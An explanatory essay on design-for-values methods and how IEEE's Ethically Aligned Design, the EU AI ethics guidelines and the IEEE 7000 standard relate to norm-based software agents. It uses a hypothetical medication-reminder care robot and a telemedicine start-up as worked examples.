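# How AI ethics guidelines carried design for values into research on software agents

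## Design for values, software agents and the ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2019

Design for values is a family of methods for building moral values, such as privacy or safety, into a technology while it is being designed. A team first names the relevant values, then decides what each one means for the product and turns it into requirements that engineers can implement and test. The methods began in research on how people use computers, and designers have since applied them in fields such as energy technology and telemedicine.

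Between 2016 and 2019, the engineering association IEEE and an expert group of the European Commission each published ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) that urged developers to build values into their designs. Meanwhile, researchers who build software agents, meaning programs and robots that act with little supervision, were looking for ways to make them follow moral rules. Judging how far the guidelines brought design for values into this research requires some concepts from both fields.

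In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) includes value sensitive design, value-based engineering, ethics-by-design and privacy-by-design in the design for values family. They share the assumption that a design favours some values over others before anyone uses it. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, give the example of the voting computers that a Dutch judge banned in 2007. The judge banned them because they did not guarantee a secret ballot and nobody could check the count independently, faults that mattered even if no official misused the machines.

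### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is the best known of these methods. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed it in the field of human-computer interaction. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. It describes three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats so that it can use the results of each to correct the others.

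In conceptual investigations, which are philosophical, the team asks whom the design affects (including those who never use it), which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" should mean in the project. Empirical investigations use social science methods such as interviews, surveys and experiments to find out how people understand those values and what they do when two of them conflict. Technical investigations examine the artefact itself. For instance, some video systems for shared offices transmit a blurred picture and others a sharp one. Blurring gives workers more privacy but makes it harder for their colleagues to see who is in. A technical investigation can also involve building a new mechanism to support a value.

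Friedman, Felten and their colleagues tried the method on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Drawing partly on rules for research with human subjects, they divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed how well Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer met these criteria from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, and neither disclosed the possible harms or benefits of a given cookie.

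So the team rebuilt the Mozilla browser. A sidebar now showed a coloured entry for each new cookie, red for those set by third parties, and clicking an entry opened a tool for managing the cookie. Evaluations during this work revealed a problem the five criteria had missed. People who are constantly asked for consent become numb to the requests and click through them, which defeats the purpose. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its concept of consent. Friedman and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept, and its best evidence for the method is that a finding about users changed the philosophical analysis.

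### The values hierarchy

The cookie team used its criteria to turn "informed consent" into a coloured sidebar, but value sensitive design has no fixed format for getting from a value to a design feature. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). His values hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm specifies a value by spelling out what respecting it involves in a given context. A design requirement specifies a norm in the same way, in terms that an engineer can meet. Each item exists for the sake of the one above it.

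His standard example is housing for laying hens. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of his lectures, gives the figures. The norms that serve the value of animal welfare include giving each hen enough living space and a nest to lay in. Two requirements in turn serve the living-space norm: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a cage height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

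Setting such numbers takes judgement, and European law has turned the same norm, enough living space, into different figures at different times and for different cages. The figure of 450 cm² comes from older rules, which the Council of the EU's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) replaced. The directive raised the minimum for ordinary cages to 550 cm² from 2003 and banned those cages from 2012. The height rule of 40 cm over 65% of the area also appears in the directive, for ordinary cages. For "enriched" cages, the directive required 750 cm² per hen, along with a nest, 15 cm of perch, and litter for pecking and scratching.

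None of the three could have been deduced from the word "welfare", and *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), which applies the hierarchy to AI, stresses that the link between levels is not deductive. A designer can still test a specification after writing it by asking, as van de Poel does, whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. For example, a cage can meet the floor area requirement and still fail on welfare if the specification leaves out the nest.

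The hierarchy also starts from a product that someone has already decided to make. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that a listener at the lecture asked van de Poel whether a person who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. He agreed that the question matters morally and that his approach does not cover it.

### Agents, norms and a refused tablet

An agent is a software system or robot that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out, so its designers cannot inspect in advance everything it will do. Umbrello and De Bellis (2018), in *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, used this point to argue for bringing value sensitive design into AI. They wrote that agents meet new situations with less and less human supervision, and that assigning responsibility after an accident comes too late. They offered the method as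 a starting framework and acknowledged that a better one might be found.

A care robot in an elderly patient's home might remind the patient every evening to take a heart tablet. If the patient refuses one evening, the robot could repeat the reminder, explain what the tablet is for, call a nurse, tell the patient's daughter, or do nothing more. None of these actions is best for the patient's health, autonomy and privacy all at once.

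To steer such a choice, agent researchers write norms. A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action in a stated context. Here is one for the robot, with figures made up for the illustration:

- **Condition:** the patient refuses a dose that the doctor has marked as critical.
- **Duty:** the robot must notify the nurse on call within ten minutes.
- **Sanction:** if ten minutes pass without a message, monitoring software records a violation and hands this patient's reminders to human staff until a technician has checked the robot.

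In compact notation, with *d* for the dose and O for "it is obligatory that":

refused(*d*) ∧ critical(*d*) → O(notify nurse within 10 minutes); on violation, transfer reminders to staff.

The sanction works by changing what the robot may do next or, in other systems, by lowering a score that the agent's planning software is designed to maximise, so it need not hurt anyone.

A normative multiagent system is a system of several agents whose behaviour is governed by explicit norms. In the patient's home, such a system could consist of the robot, an automatic pill dispenser and the pharmacy's ordering program. "Explicit" means that the norms are stored as data that the agents or a monitor can read, separate from the rest of the code. Staff can then change the ten minutes to five without rewriting three programs. The designers can also choose whether to make a violation impossible, for example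 by locking a function, or to allow it but impose a sanction.

This kind of norm specifies what a running machine must do, as in "Notify the nurse within ten minutes", whereas a norm at the middle level of van de Poel's hierarchy, such as "A hen should have enough living space", specifies what the designer's cage must achieve. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), a proposal for overseeing AI systems from outside, combines the two. Its hierarchy starts from values and ends in requirements that concern only the system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can check them without knowing what happens inside. The robot's norm could be checked this way, since the refusal is an input and the message to the nurse is an output.

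A values hierarchy for the robot might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Someone able to help must learn of a missed critical dose | The doctor marks critical doses in the schedule; the robot notifies the nurse within ten minutes of a refusal |
| Autonomy | The robot must accept a competent patient's refusal | The robot explains the tablet's purpose and repeats the reminder once at most; it never threatens or deceives |
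| Privacy | News of a refusal may reach only people the patient has approved | A settings screen lists the recipients and the patient can change it at any time; the robot deletes its records after 30 days |

The table is one of several defensible versions. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, a study of robots for elderly care, derives requirements from respect for human autonomy in much the same way. It adds that autonomy need not be the main value in every such design.

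Suppose the patient has removed the nurse from the list of recipients and then refuses a critical dose. The health row requires the robot to send a message that the privacy row forbids. Whether the robot should send it depends largely on what "privacy" means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy for a health app, and they also apply to the robot. If privacy is secrecy, the robot should collect as little information as it can and perhaps not record the refusal at all. If privacy is control over one's own information, the robot should follow the patient's settings. If privacy is contextual integrity, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds, information should flow according to the norms of its context. The robot may then report the refusal to the nurse, who would ordinarily receive such medical news, but not to an insurer.

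Van de Poel also classifies ways of handling conflicts between values. In one, a team gives each value a weight and adds up the weighted scores. His slides compare three designs scored on privacy and explainability. With privacy weighted 3 and explainability 2, design A wins with 17 points (3×5 + 2×1), ahead of C with 16 and B with 15. If the two values have equal weight, C comes first. Van de Poel concludes that calculation is not necessarily more objective than the alternatives, because the result depends on choices of scale that may be arbitrary.

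The team could instead set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all, such as a message saying that a dose was missed but not why. It could look for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as a robot that offers to connect the patient to the nurse so that the patient can tell the nurse directly. Or it could specify one of the values differently. The patient might agree on the first day that the nurse will always hear about critical doses, which preserves privacy, understood as control, and satisfies the health norm. But Friedman's criteria for informed consent include the right to withdraw at any time, and the conflict returns if the patient does so.

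### Which values ought to count?

The main objection to value sensitive design is that it gives no basis for deciding which values count, such as why health, autonomy and privacy belong in that table and a daughter's peace of mind does not. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that taking values from stakeholders shows what people value, which is a separate matter from what they ought to value. Interviews about the robot might show that the daughter wants to know everything, the nurses want fewer alarms and the patient wants to be left alone, but more interviews would not establish whose wishes should take priority. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists this problem among the most prominent challenges to the method, together with a lack of justification for trade-offs and a tendency to hide the designers' own voice behind the stakeholders'.

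Some versions of the complaint are easier to answer than others. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* points out that the literature counts morning tea and a walk in the woods as values, though neither is a moral value. The broad definition in Friedman and colleagues does include such things, but the same chapter separately lists values "with ethical import", and the method does not ask designers to protect morning tea. The chapter is more open to criticism for warning against deriving "ought" from "is" and then saying that values depend substantively on people's interests and desires, which are themselves facts.

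Defenders reply that a single moral theory would not help. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports that Friedman and her co-author David Hendry decline to adopt one because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They instead offer a list of thirteen values, including privacy, autonomy, human welfare and calmness, as a heuristic for noticing what a design affects, and they concede that the list is incomplete. Van de Poel concedes more to the critics. He notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of race, but that this does not make discrimination valuable. He therefore argues that designers should examine, if possible in a joint deliberation, whether there are good reasons to pursue what stakeholders say they value.

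Asking for reasons partly answers the objection, because it can remove a prejudice from the list and add a value that no interviewee mentioned. It does not settle whether the robot should call the nurse, since good reasons support both health and privacy. The objection therefore weakens the case for value sensitive design as a source of moral authority more than the case for it as a procedure for designers who already have a defensible set of values. In March 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still found the method poorly equipped to distinguish ethical values from user preferences.

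One remedy is to take the list of values from an authoritative body, such as the European Commission's expert group. Van de Poel considers this source alongside designers, stakeholders, moral theory and values that an AI system elicits from people, and finds none of the five sufficient alone. An official list may reflect a legitimate consensus in society, but the fact that a body endorses a value does not establish that designers ought to follow it. The entries may also be too general for a particular product. A designer who finds "privacy" in an official document still has to translate it into norms and design requirements.

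### The two sets of guidelines

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an international professional association that also writes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. In 2016 it launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, whose volunteer committees wrote three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). Among other things, EAD advises designers to identify the norms of the community in which an agent will work and build those norms into it. Also in 2016, IEEE's Computer Society began a separate project, P7000, to write a standard process for handling ethical concerns in system design (Spiekermann and Winkler, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, 2020).

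The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (the EU expert group) in June 2018. It had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and its first task was to write ethics guidelines. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. They are not legally binding, but they carried more political weight than a professional association's advice because the Commission had appointed the group while preparing its AI policy.

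| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | IEEE publishes EAD Version 1 and invites comments |
| December 2017 | IEEE publishes EAD Version 2 |
| June 2018 | The European Commission sets up the EU expert group |
| December 2018 | The EU expert group publishes draft guidelines for consultation |
| March 2019 | IEEE publishes EAD First Edition |
| April 2019 | The EU expert group publishes its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |

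A channel here is a route by which people, texts, procedures or money carry an idea from one field to another, in this case from design for values to agent research through these documents. Sarah Spiekermann was one such person. She helped to start P7000, served as its vice-chair and wrote its first drafts, and she and Winkler name the value sensitive design community as the main predecessor of their own method. A citation is the clearest sign that a text has carried an idea. A procedure carries an idea when engineers follow its steps, even if they do not know where the steps came from, and money does so when a funder makes ethics a condition of a grant.

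Similarity between the guidelines and research on software agents does not by itself show that the guidelines carried design for values into that research. Agent researchers had their own tradition of writing obligations and prohibitions in logic, which predates all of the guidelines. Van de Poel's hierarchy was published in 2013, three years before EAD Version 1. *Governance by Glass-Box* appeared in 2019, when the guidelines were receiving the most publicity, but it cites van de Poel for its step from requirements back up to values.

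## How IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design tells designers to put values into agents

More than a hundred volunteers in eight committees wrote Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD, 2016). One committee's chapter, on embedding values into autonomous systems, deals most directly with how an agent should behave. For each problem, it gives some background, a "candidate recommendation" and a reading list. IEEE received over two hundred pages of public comments on Version 1 as a whole. The matching chapter of the First Edition (2019) keeps the same structure, but the committee rewrote much of the reasoning.

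### Norms in place of values

It is unclear exactly what a value is, and in 2016 the committee found it hard to picture a program with a component that corresponds to one. Norms seemed easier to implement, because the committee treats a norm as an instruction to act in a defined way in a defined context, and programs consist largely of such instructions.

The committee argued that a community's network of norms probably reflects its values. An agent that implements this network will therefore reflect them too, even if nobody can point to the lines of code that represent privacy or fairness.

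IEEE's First Edition repeats the argument with less confidence. In 2016 the committee called embedding norms "a realistic goal", but in 2019 it wrote that this "may be a more realistic goal". It also added the premise that norms can be observed in human behaviour, and it distinguished the wording of a norm from the number needed to apply it. A robot needs a specific distance to follow "Do not stand too close to people", just as the care robot needs the figure of ten minutes to carry out its duty to notify the nurse.

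The committee's designer starts from the norms that people already follow and assumes that adopting them brings in the values too, whereas van de Poel's hierarchy starts from values.

That assumption is shaky, partly because a single norm can serve several values. Suppose the care robot must knock on the bedroom door and wait for an answer. This norm protects the patient's privacy and also her health, because a robot that enters unannounced could frighten someone with a weak heart. Which value the norm serves usually makes no difference, but it does when nobody answers. If the norm is there for privacy, waiting a while longer may be right, but if it is there for health, the robot should go in and look. A robot that has only the norm stays outside. The committee warned that agents would meet situations their designers could not anticipate, and in those situations the purpose of a norm matters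 most.

Norms can also conflict, and a list of norms doesn't show which one takes priority. Two care homes could have the same list and differ only in which norm gives way when a patient refuses a critical dose. Much of the difference between their values would then lie in how they rank the norms. IEEE's Version 1 handles conflicts by ranking values, although the committee had found no computational form for values. The First Edition largely fixes this by ranking norms instead, and designers can store that ranking as a hierarchy. For instance, a general prohibition on harming people typically overrides a more specific norm against lying.

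The committee claims that a community's norms, taken as a whole, reflect its values, but it tells designers to collect the norms that bear on the agent's task. A robot with forty norms about medicines would have only a small sample of the community's norms. That sample might include the duty to report a refusal but leave out the tact that governs when and how a nurse would mention it.

Norms can still be the right thing to program despite these problems, because staff can read, test and correct a norm, which they cannot do with an instruction to respect privacy. The weak point is the inference that an agent that follows the norms will also respect the values behind them. Designers could strengthen this inference by recording which values each norm serves, as a values hierarchy does. Version 1 comes close to this when it asks designers to state their reasons for any ranking of values.

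### Identifying the community's norms

The committee divides the work into three goals and expects designers to go round them repeatedly. Their wording changed between the two editions:

| Step | Version 1 (2016) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | "Identifying the norms and eliciting the values" of a community | "Identifying the norms" of the community |
| Implement | "Implementing the norms and values of that community" | "Computationally implementing the norms of that community" |
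| Evaluate | "Evaluating the alignment and compatibility" of norms and values between humans and machines | Evaluating whether the machine's norms are "conforming to the norms reflective of that community" |

The 2019 version no longer uses the word "values" in any of the three goals. The word appears only in the sentence that introduces them, where the committee refers to embedding norms "and, by implication, values".

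Designers begin the first step by describing the agent's task and the community in which it will work. Laws are easier to identify because they are written down, but researchers have to gather social and moral norms from behaviour, language, customs and objects. These norms differ between nations and even between families. They also differ by task, so a self-driving car needs different norms from a hospital robot. The committee therefore abandoned the idea of a universal list. The step should produce a documented set of norms for one community and one kind of task, and IEEE's Version 1 proposes that researchers make such sets available to designers.

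For the care robot, the designers must first decide whose norms to study. The patient's household, the nursing service and the town are all communities, and they may disagree. Say the designers choose the nursing service and its patients, follow home visits for a month and interview everyone involved. They might come back with three norms:

- A nurse hears about every missed critical dose.
- Nobody tells relatives about a refusal without asking the patient.
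- One repeated reminder is helpful, and a third is nagging.

They might also notice that nurses regularly break the second norm when the relative is the one who collects the prescriptions. The robot could copy what nurses do or what they think they ought to do, and observation alone cannot settle which it should copy. Manders-Huits objects to value sensitive design on the grounds that what people value may differ from what they ought to value, and this objection applies just as well to norms.

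IEEE's First Edition partly answers this question by saying that universal human rights must limit the norms designers implement. The committee cites an article by van de Poel on experimental technology for this point. The limit excludes the worst local customs, but it would give designers little help in deciding how much to tell the relative with the prescriptions.

The First Edition treats a single person as the smallest community, and the committee uses a care robot to show the limits on that person's preferences. A patient may choose how often the robot checks in, but a user may not have it use derogatory language about social groups, because the norms of the wider community override that preference.

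The First Edition also covers how agents should update their norms, since researchers will have missed some and communities drop old ones and adopt new ones. The committee wants agents to compare people's behaviour with what the agents' current norms predict, ask for guidance when they are too uncertain, take instruction, and respond to feedback after a violation. For example, if nurses stop wanting messages at night, the robot could notice that they ignore its messages and propose a change. But the committee warns against letting a system learn new norms without public or expert review. It suggests forms of review ranging from a log that users can consult to a vote by a representative panel, and says that best practices still have to emerge.

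### Moral overload and the larger stakeholder groups

The committee uses the term "moral overload" for when an agent is subject to conflicting norms or values. It cites a 2012 article on the subject by Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft. The reading list also includes a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. According to the poll's title, the answer depends on who owns the robot, which makes it hard to derive a single ranking of values from public opinion.

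Version 1 of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design recommends that designers rank values, giving priority to "the shared set of values of the larger stakeholder groups", and explain their reasons so that an outsider can follow them. A "common good principle" may help when groups rank the values differently. Since priorities can shift with the context or over time, the committee suggests asking users about them or having the system learn from users' responses.

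An obvious objection is that this lets majorities decide for minorities. In a care home with 40 residents, for example, 30 might want their families to hear about every missed dose and ten might not, one of them because her son is pressing her to sell her house. If the robots follow the larger group's ranking, they will tell her son whenever she misses a dose.

The committee's own example suggests that the rule was meant to protect the many people who use a product from the few who make or commission it. A self-driving car, it wrote, should follow the priorities of its intended users even if an individual designer, manufacturer or client disagrees. That aim is reasonable, but the rule's wording is much broader than the example and would let the thirty residents outvote the ten on the ten's own privacy.

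The chapter's next issue, on bias, contains part of a reply. The committee calls for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented people when designers decide which values and norms to prioritise. It includes people whom the technology itself makes vulnerable, such as passengers in a driverless car or workers beside a 400-pound robot. It wants members of the affected groups to take part from design through to testing and marketing, and it tells designers to contact advocacy groups because no single voice represents everyone. Elsewhere in the chapter it expects stricter criteria of trustworthiness where users are more vulnerable, and all of these provisions apply to the residents of the care home.

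So the ten residents would get a hearing. It is less clear what the designers should do if the thirty still rank the values the other way afterwards. The committee asks designers to be open about such conflicts but does not say which of its two recommendations takes priority. In this case, a separate setting for each resident would make the vote unnecessary, and van de Poel lists such redesign among his ways of handling value conflicts. The committee's advice on moral overload does not mention looking for such a redesign.

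IEEE's First Edition drops the phrase about larger stakeholder groups and says the car's priorities should reflect "the laws and norms of the population in which the A/IS are deployed" (A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems). That population includes pedestrians, whereas the "target user population" of 2016 did not obviously include them. The norms that researchers identify must also represent vulnerable groups, not only the "dominant subgroup". But the committee writes that a community may have to be persuaded to accept systems that favour international law over racist or sexist local practices.

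These changes answer the objection better than Version 1 did, since the ten residents can now appeal to a standard that the thirty did not set. They leave two gaps. The committee does not describe the new democratic processes that it thinks disputes between a community and a manufacturer may require. And human rights can support both sides of a conflict, as when protecting a patient's health would mean intruding on her privacy.

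The First Edition also proposes that a system that detects a norm conflict should consult representatives of the community, such as elected officials or randomly chosen members. When someone refuses a heart tablet, the robot has no time to do this, so it needs a default response. Consultation afterwards can improve the rule for later refusals.

### Building the norms into software

The second step is to use the list of norms and their priorities to produce a working agent. In an issue heading in IEEE's Version 1, the committee states that it is "not clear" how to build such norms into a computational architecture, and its recommendation amounts to encouraging research.

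Ethically Aligned Design sorts existing attempts to put values into agents into two kinds. In a top-down approach, engineers write norms or principles into the system, which uses them to judge possible actions. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns acceptable behaviour from experience, somewhat as a child does. The committee adds that machines lack a child's ability to feel pain and empathise with others.

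A top-down care robot would contain the nursing service's rule about critical doses more or less as written. Its makers could inspect the rule, but the robot would have no guidance when a patient hides the tablet under a napkin instead of accepting or refusing it. A bottom-up robot would learn from records of what nurses did after thousands of refusals. It might respond sensibly to the hidden tablet, but it might also learn to tell the relatives who collect prescriptions about refusals, because the nurses did.

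IEEE's First Edition notes that top-down systems cannot adapt and that bottom-up systems learn without constraints, and it also describes hybrids that combine the two approaches. In one common design, a learning component proposes an action, and a separate "gateway" with explicit rules checks it before the robot acts. The care robot's planner might propose a third reminder because reminders have worked before, and the gateway would block it because the norm allows only one repetition. In another design, the robot learns the norms but chooses between actions in a logical format that engineers can verify. The committee recommended research on several approaches at once and warned against deploying any of these experimental systems before testing.

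The First Edition also stopped treating failure as an exception. It calls norm violations "unavoidable" and says designers should select a few strict norms that the agent must never break and have a fail-safe monitor them. If the agent breaks one, the fail-safe disables or restricts it until someone has found the cause. The committee suggests that the fail-safe should not adapt its own parameters while running, so that it stays dependable. Switching off a care robot would endanger a patient who relies on it for medicine reminders, so its fail-safe would have to hand the reminders over to staff. The committee also wants a public database of past failures that records what went wrong and how those responsible dealt with it.

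Ethically Aligned Design also requires that engineers be able to trace each norm from the original research to the finished system, along with the contexts in which it applies and its weight against other norms. If the robot tells a relative too much, an inspector could then find out whether the error came from the researchers who recorded the norm or the programmers who implemented it.

### Evaluating the result

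In the third step, people from the community test the finished agent, and evaluators judge whether its norms suit the community. The committee prefers testing to begin in a protected area and continue for as long as the agent is in use. IEEE's Version 1 gives Japan's Tokku zones as an example of such an area. For the care robot, this could mean a test flat where patients refuse doses, hide tablets and change their privacy settings while observers check who receives a message.

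Version 1 states that "the goal of compatibility may be preferred over that of alignment", since the committee took "alignment" to suggest mainly similarity to human norms. It rejected the idea that a robot should behave as people expect one another to, because people apply some norms only to humans and others only to machines. Norms about expressing emotion make little sense for a machine that has no emotions, and people may expect a machine to destroy itself to save a human, so a robot with exactly human norms would not meet their expectations.

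Ethically Aligned Design did not define compatibility. One workable definition is that the robot and the people around it can each follow their own norms without making the other break theirs. For example, when a patient is in tears, a nurse should sit down with him and the robot should call the nurse. These norms are compatible, although a measure of similarity would count the difference against the robot. Recording every conversation would be incompatible with a norm that visitors can speak to the patient in confidence.

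The committee did not keep to its own distinction. Its next recommendation describes compatibility as "so-called value alignment or compliance", and the text soon uses "value alignment" without qualification. The First Edition dropped the remark about preferring compatibility but kept the reason for it, with a new example (people expect a robot worker to do without regular breaks). It now says evaluators should use "the norms that the community expects the A/IS to follow". This standard is easier to apply because researchers can ask patients what they expect of a robot and no longer need a theory of how two different sets of norms fit together.

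### A minimum level that outsiders can check

Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* acknowledges that even the designers of a machine-learning system may be unable to guarantee that it is aligned with human values. Outsiders often cannot see the training data, and in 2016 there was no agreed method for certifying that a system adheres to human norms. The committee therefore asked regulators to work with users, developers and designers to define "a minimum level of value alignment and compliance". A system would have to reach this level before deployment, and a third party would have to be able to check that it had.

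To help with the checking, the committee suggested that systems could keep a log of their changes and behaviour, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that developers could favour methods that are easier to inspect, such as logic-based AI. It also mentioned the "consequence engine" of the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues, which simulates the results of each of a robot's possible next actions before the robot chooses one.

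For the care robot, a minimum level might require, with invented figures, that in 1,000 staged refusals of a critical dose, the nurse receives the message in time at least 995 times and no message reaches anyone the patient has not approved. An inspector could test whether the robot meets this requirement. Like van de Poel's thresholds, it sets a minimum for each value. Somebody must still choose those minimums, here by deciding to tolerate up to five late messages but no leaks. The committee gave no scale for measuring a "level" of alignment.

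In its recommendation on third-party evaluation, the First Edition drops the minimum and instead tells designers to build and document their systems so that evaluators can use strong methods. IEEE grades these methods by the strength of the evidence they produce. A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour the system allows in a range of scenarios, while tests on a sample of scenarios justify less confidence. Evaluators should say which kind of evidence they have. They can also use a "red team", a group that tries to make the system break its norms. This guidance is more useful to an inspector than anything in Version 1. Without a minimum level, however, a hospital that wants to buy the robot would learn how good the evidence is but not whether the result is good enough.

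All these checks compare the agent's behaviour with its norms. It is harder to test whether the norms reflect the community's values, as the committee's main argument assumes. The other criteria in Version 1, such as people's approval of the agent and their trust in it, come closest to testing this, but they are fallible. A patient may like the care robot without ever having found out whom it notifies. The same chapter cites research on emergency evacuations as evidence that people willingly follow even strange requests from a robot, and the First Edition accordingly refers to "appropriate" trust.

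### Where EAD cites design for values

Friedman and Spiekermann appear in a different chapter of IEEE's Version 1, on methods for ethical research and design. The chapter's committee wanted "values-aligned design methodology" to become an essential focus for organisations that work on AI. In a reading list on interdisciplinary education, the committee names Friedman's value sensitive design and Spiekermann's value-based design as approaches that build an analysis of values into system design.

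The description that follows fits Friedman's method badly, because that method draws on the people whom a design affects. According to the list, senior executives and members of the innovation team identify the values, perhaps with the support of a chief officer appointed for the purpose, and then break them down to find ways of building them in. The list recommends Spiekermann's textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, for more on both approaches. In Version 1, the values that count are thus those of executives and their teams in this reading list, but those of the affected community in the chapter on embedding.

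IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the public comments on Version 2 as they arrived. Delft Design for Values' *Designing for Well-Being and Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2017) reports that the institute's executive director, Virginia Dignum, and several of its other researchers contributed to this version. The Version 2 chapter, IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, changed the "values-aligned" methodology to a "value-based" one and "an essential focus" to "the essential focus". The corresponding reading list kept Spiekermann's textbook and dropped the entry on Friedman.

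The evidence that Spiekermann influenced the new wording is weak. Version 1 had used "value-based" for her method, but it had also used "values-based design" as a general term, and the executive summary of the First Edition returns to that spelling.

The First Edition's embedding chapter cites more of this literature than its predecessor did. The reading list on norm conflicts again includes a text by Friedman and her colleagues, described there as a comprehensive introduction. Two other citations support specific advice. The committee cites van de Poel's article for the limit that human rights place on norms, and offers Oetzel and Spiekermann's method for assessing privacy risks as a model for anticipating norm violations. The chapter does not cite van de Poel's 2013 paper on the values hierarchy, even though the chapter's main argument concerns the relation between values and norms.

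The procedure also has no step like Friedman's conceptual investigation of what a word like "privacy" should mean. Designers who follow the three steps still choose a meaning. For example, if they give the care robot the nurses' norms for passing on medical news, it will respect privacy in Nissenbaum's sense of contextual integrity. The designers will have chosen her conception over privacy as secrecy or as personal control without comparing the three.

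## The IEEE 7000 standard and tests of ethics methods on engineers

Besides writing *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), IEEE's Global Initiative proposed standards projects to IEEE. A standard can give companies something that EAD's advice did not: a fixed series of steps that a manager can schedule and an outsider can check. The first of these projects, P7000, led to the standard IEEE 7000-2021. (The "P" marks an unfinished project, and IEEE drops it on approval.)

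### From the initiative to a standard

IEEE (2021) dates the authorisation of P7000 to 30 June 2016, about six months before Version 1 of EAD appeared, so the project can't have grown out of the published guidelines. But the two had people in common. In the front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, the working group thanks John C. Havens, who ran the Global Initiative, and the keywords include "ethically aligned design". One member of the working group, Brandt Dainow, also co-wrote the European Commission's guidance on ethics by design for research projects.

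Design for values was part of the plan for P7000 from the start. The project's original scope, which StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7000 model process addressing ethical concerns during system design* reproduces, lists value-sensitive design among the expected ingredients of the process. This explicit mention is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two sets of steps.

Developing IEEE 7000 took almost five years. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, more than 30 experts held over 100 calls and received more than 1,000 written comments and change requests. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE lists it as active, with no revision under way.

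The IEEE 7000 standard is voluntary. According to its introduction, it is easier to apply in organisations whose leaders already care about ethical values, consult widely and set aside enough time, but these organisations probably need it least.

### The five processes in a telemedicine firm

Spiekermann developed value-based engineering alongside the standard, and the method's stages largely match the standard's five processes. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the stages with a start-up they call TM. Patients would describe their symptoms by video to one of TM's general practitioners, who would refer them to a specialist rated highly by other doctors.

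The team first explores the context by describing how the system will operate, which outside services it depends on and whom it affects. TM planned to buy its video software and cloud storage from other companies, so a breach at the cloud provider could destroy patients' trust in TM even if its own software was secure. The team also identified who would supply each kind of data and what they would expect in return. Specialists would expect their colleagues' ratings of them to stay confidential, but TM might want to make money from those ratings.

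The output is a description of the planned operation and a list of stakeholders. TM's list had 20 entries, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation.

**Eliciting and ranking values.** Representatives of the stakeholders then answer three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have for everyone it affects? (utilitarianism)
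- What could widespread use do to people's character? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values found so far matter so much that you would want a universal law to protect them? (duty ethics)

A fourth question should come from the philosophical tradition of the region where the system will operate, but the TM study used only the three Western questions.

TM's business plan had listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The questions produced 467 ideas about values, 253 positive and 214 negative. Stakeholders worried that doctors who rated one another would become competitive and dishonest, and that patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note. A "value expert", a role the method creates, spent several days sorting the ideas into 14 core values. For example, anonymity, data security and control over one's data became "value qualities" of privacy, meaning specific ways privacy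 shows itself in the service.

The three questions respond to Manders-Huits, who had urged designers to commit to explicit ethical theories, but they address only part of her objection. A moral theory can prompt people to notice a harm, but someone still has to decide how much that harm matters, and the three theories often imply different answers. The TM team identified core values by counting how often each came up, and Spiekermann and Winkler themselves warn that frequent values can displace more important ones.

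To rank the values, the researchers and TM's chief executive moved the 14 clusters around on a table. The researchers advised him to put knowledge first and turn TM into a network where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses. He chose equality instead, so that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. This choice affected the architecture, because a knowledge network would have had to store and share a lot of patient data securely, whereas the equality version would keep as little as possible.

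Following the philosopher Max Scheler, Spiekermann and Winkler hold that values have a natural order, in which respect ranks above efficiency because people value respect for its own sake. That may help to rank efficiency, but it's hard to see how it would decide between knowledge and equality, both of which people value for their own sake. In practice the chief executive decided, though the method requires stakeholders to broadly support the ranking and executives to endorse it publicly.

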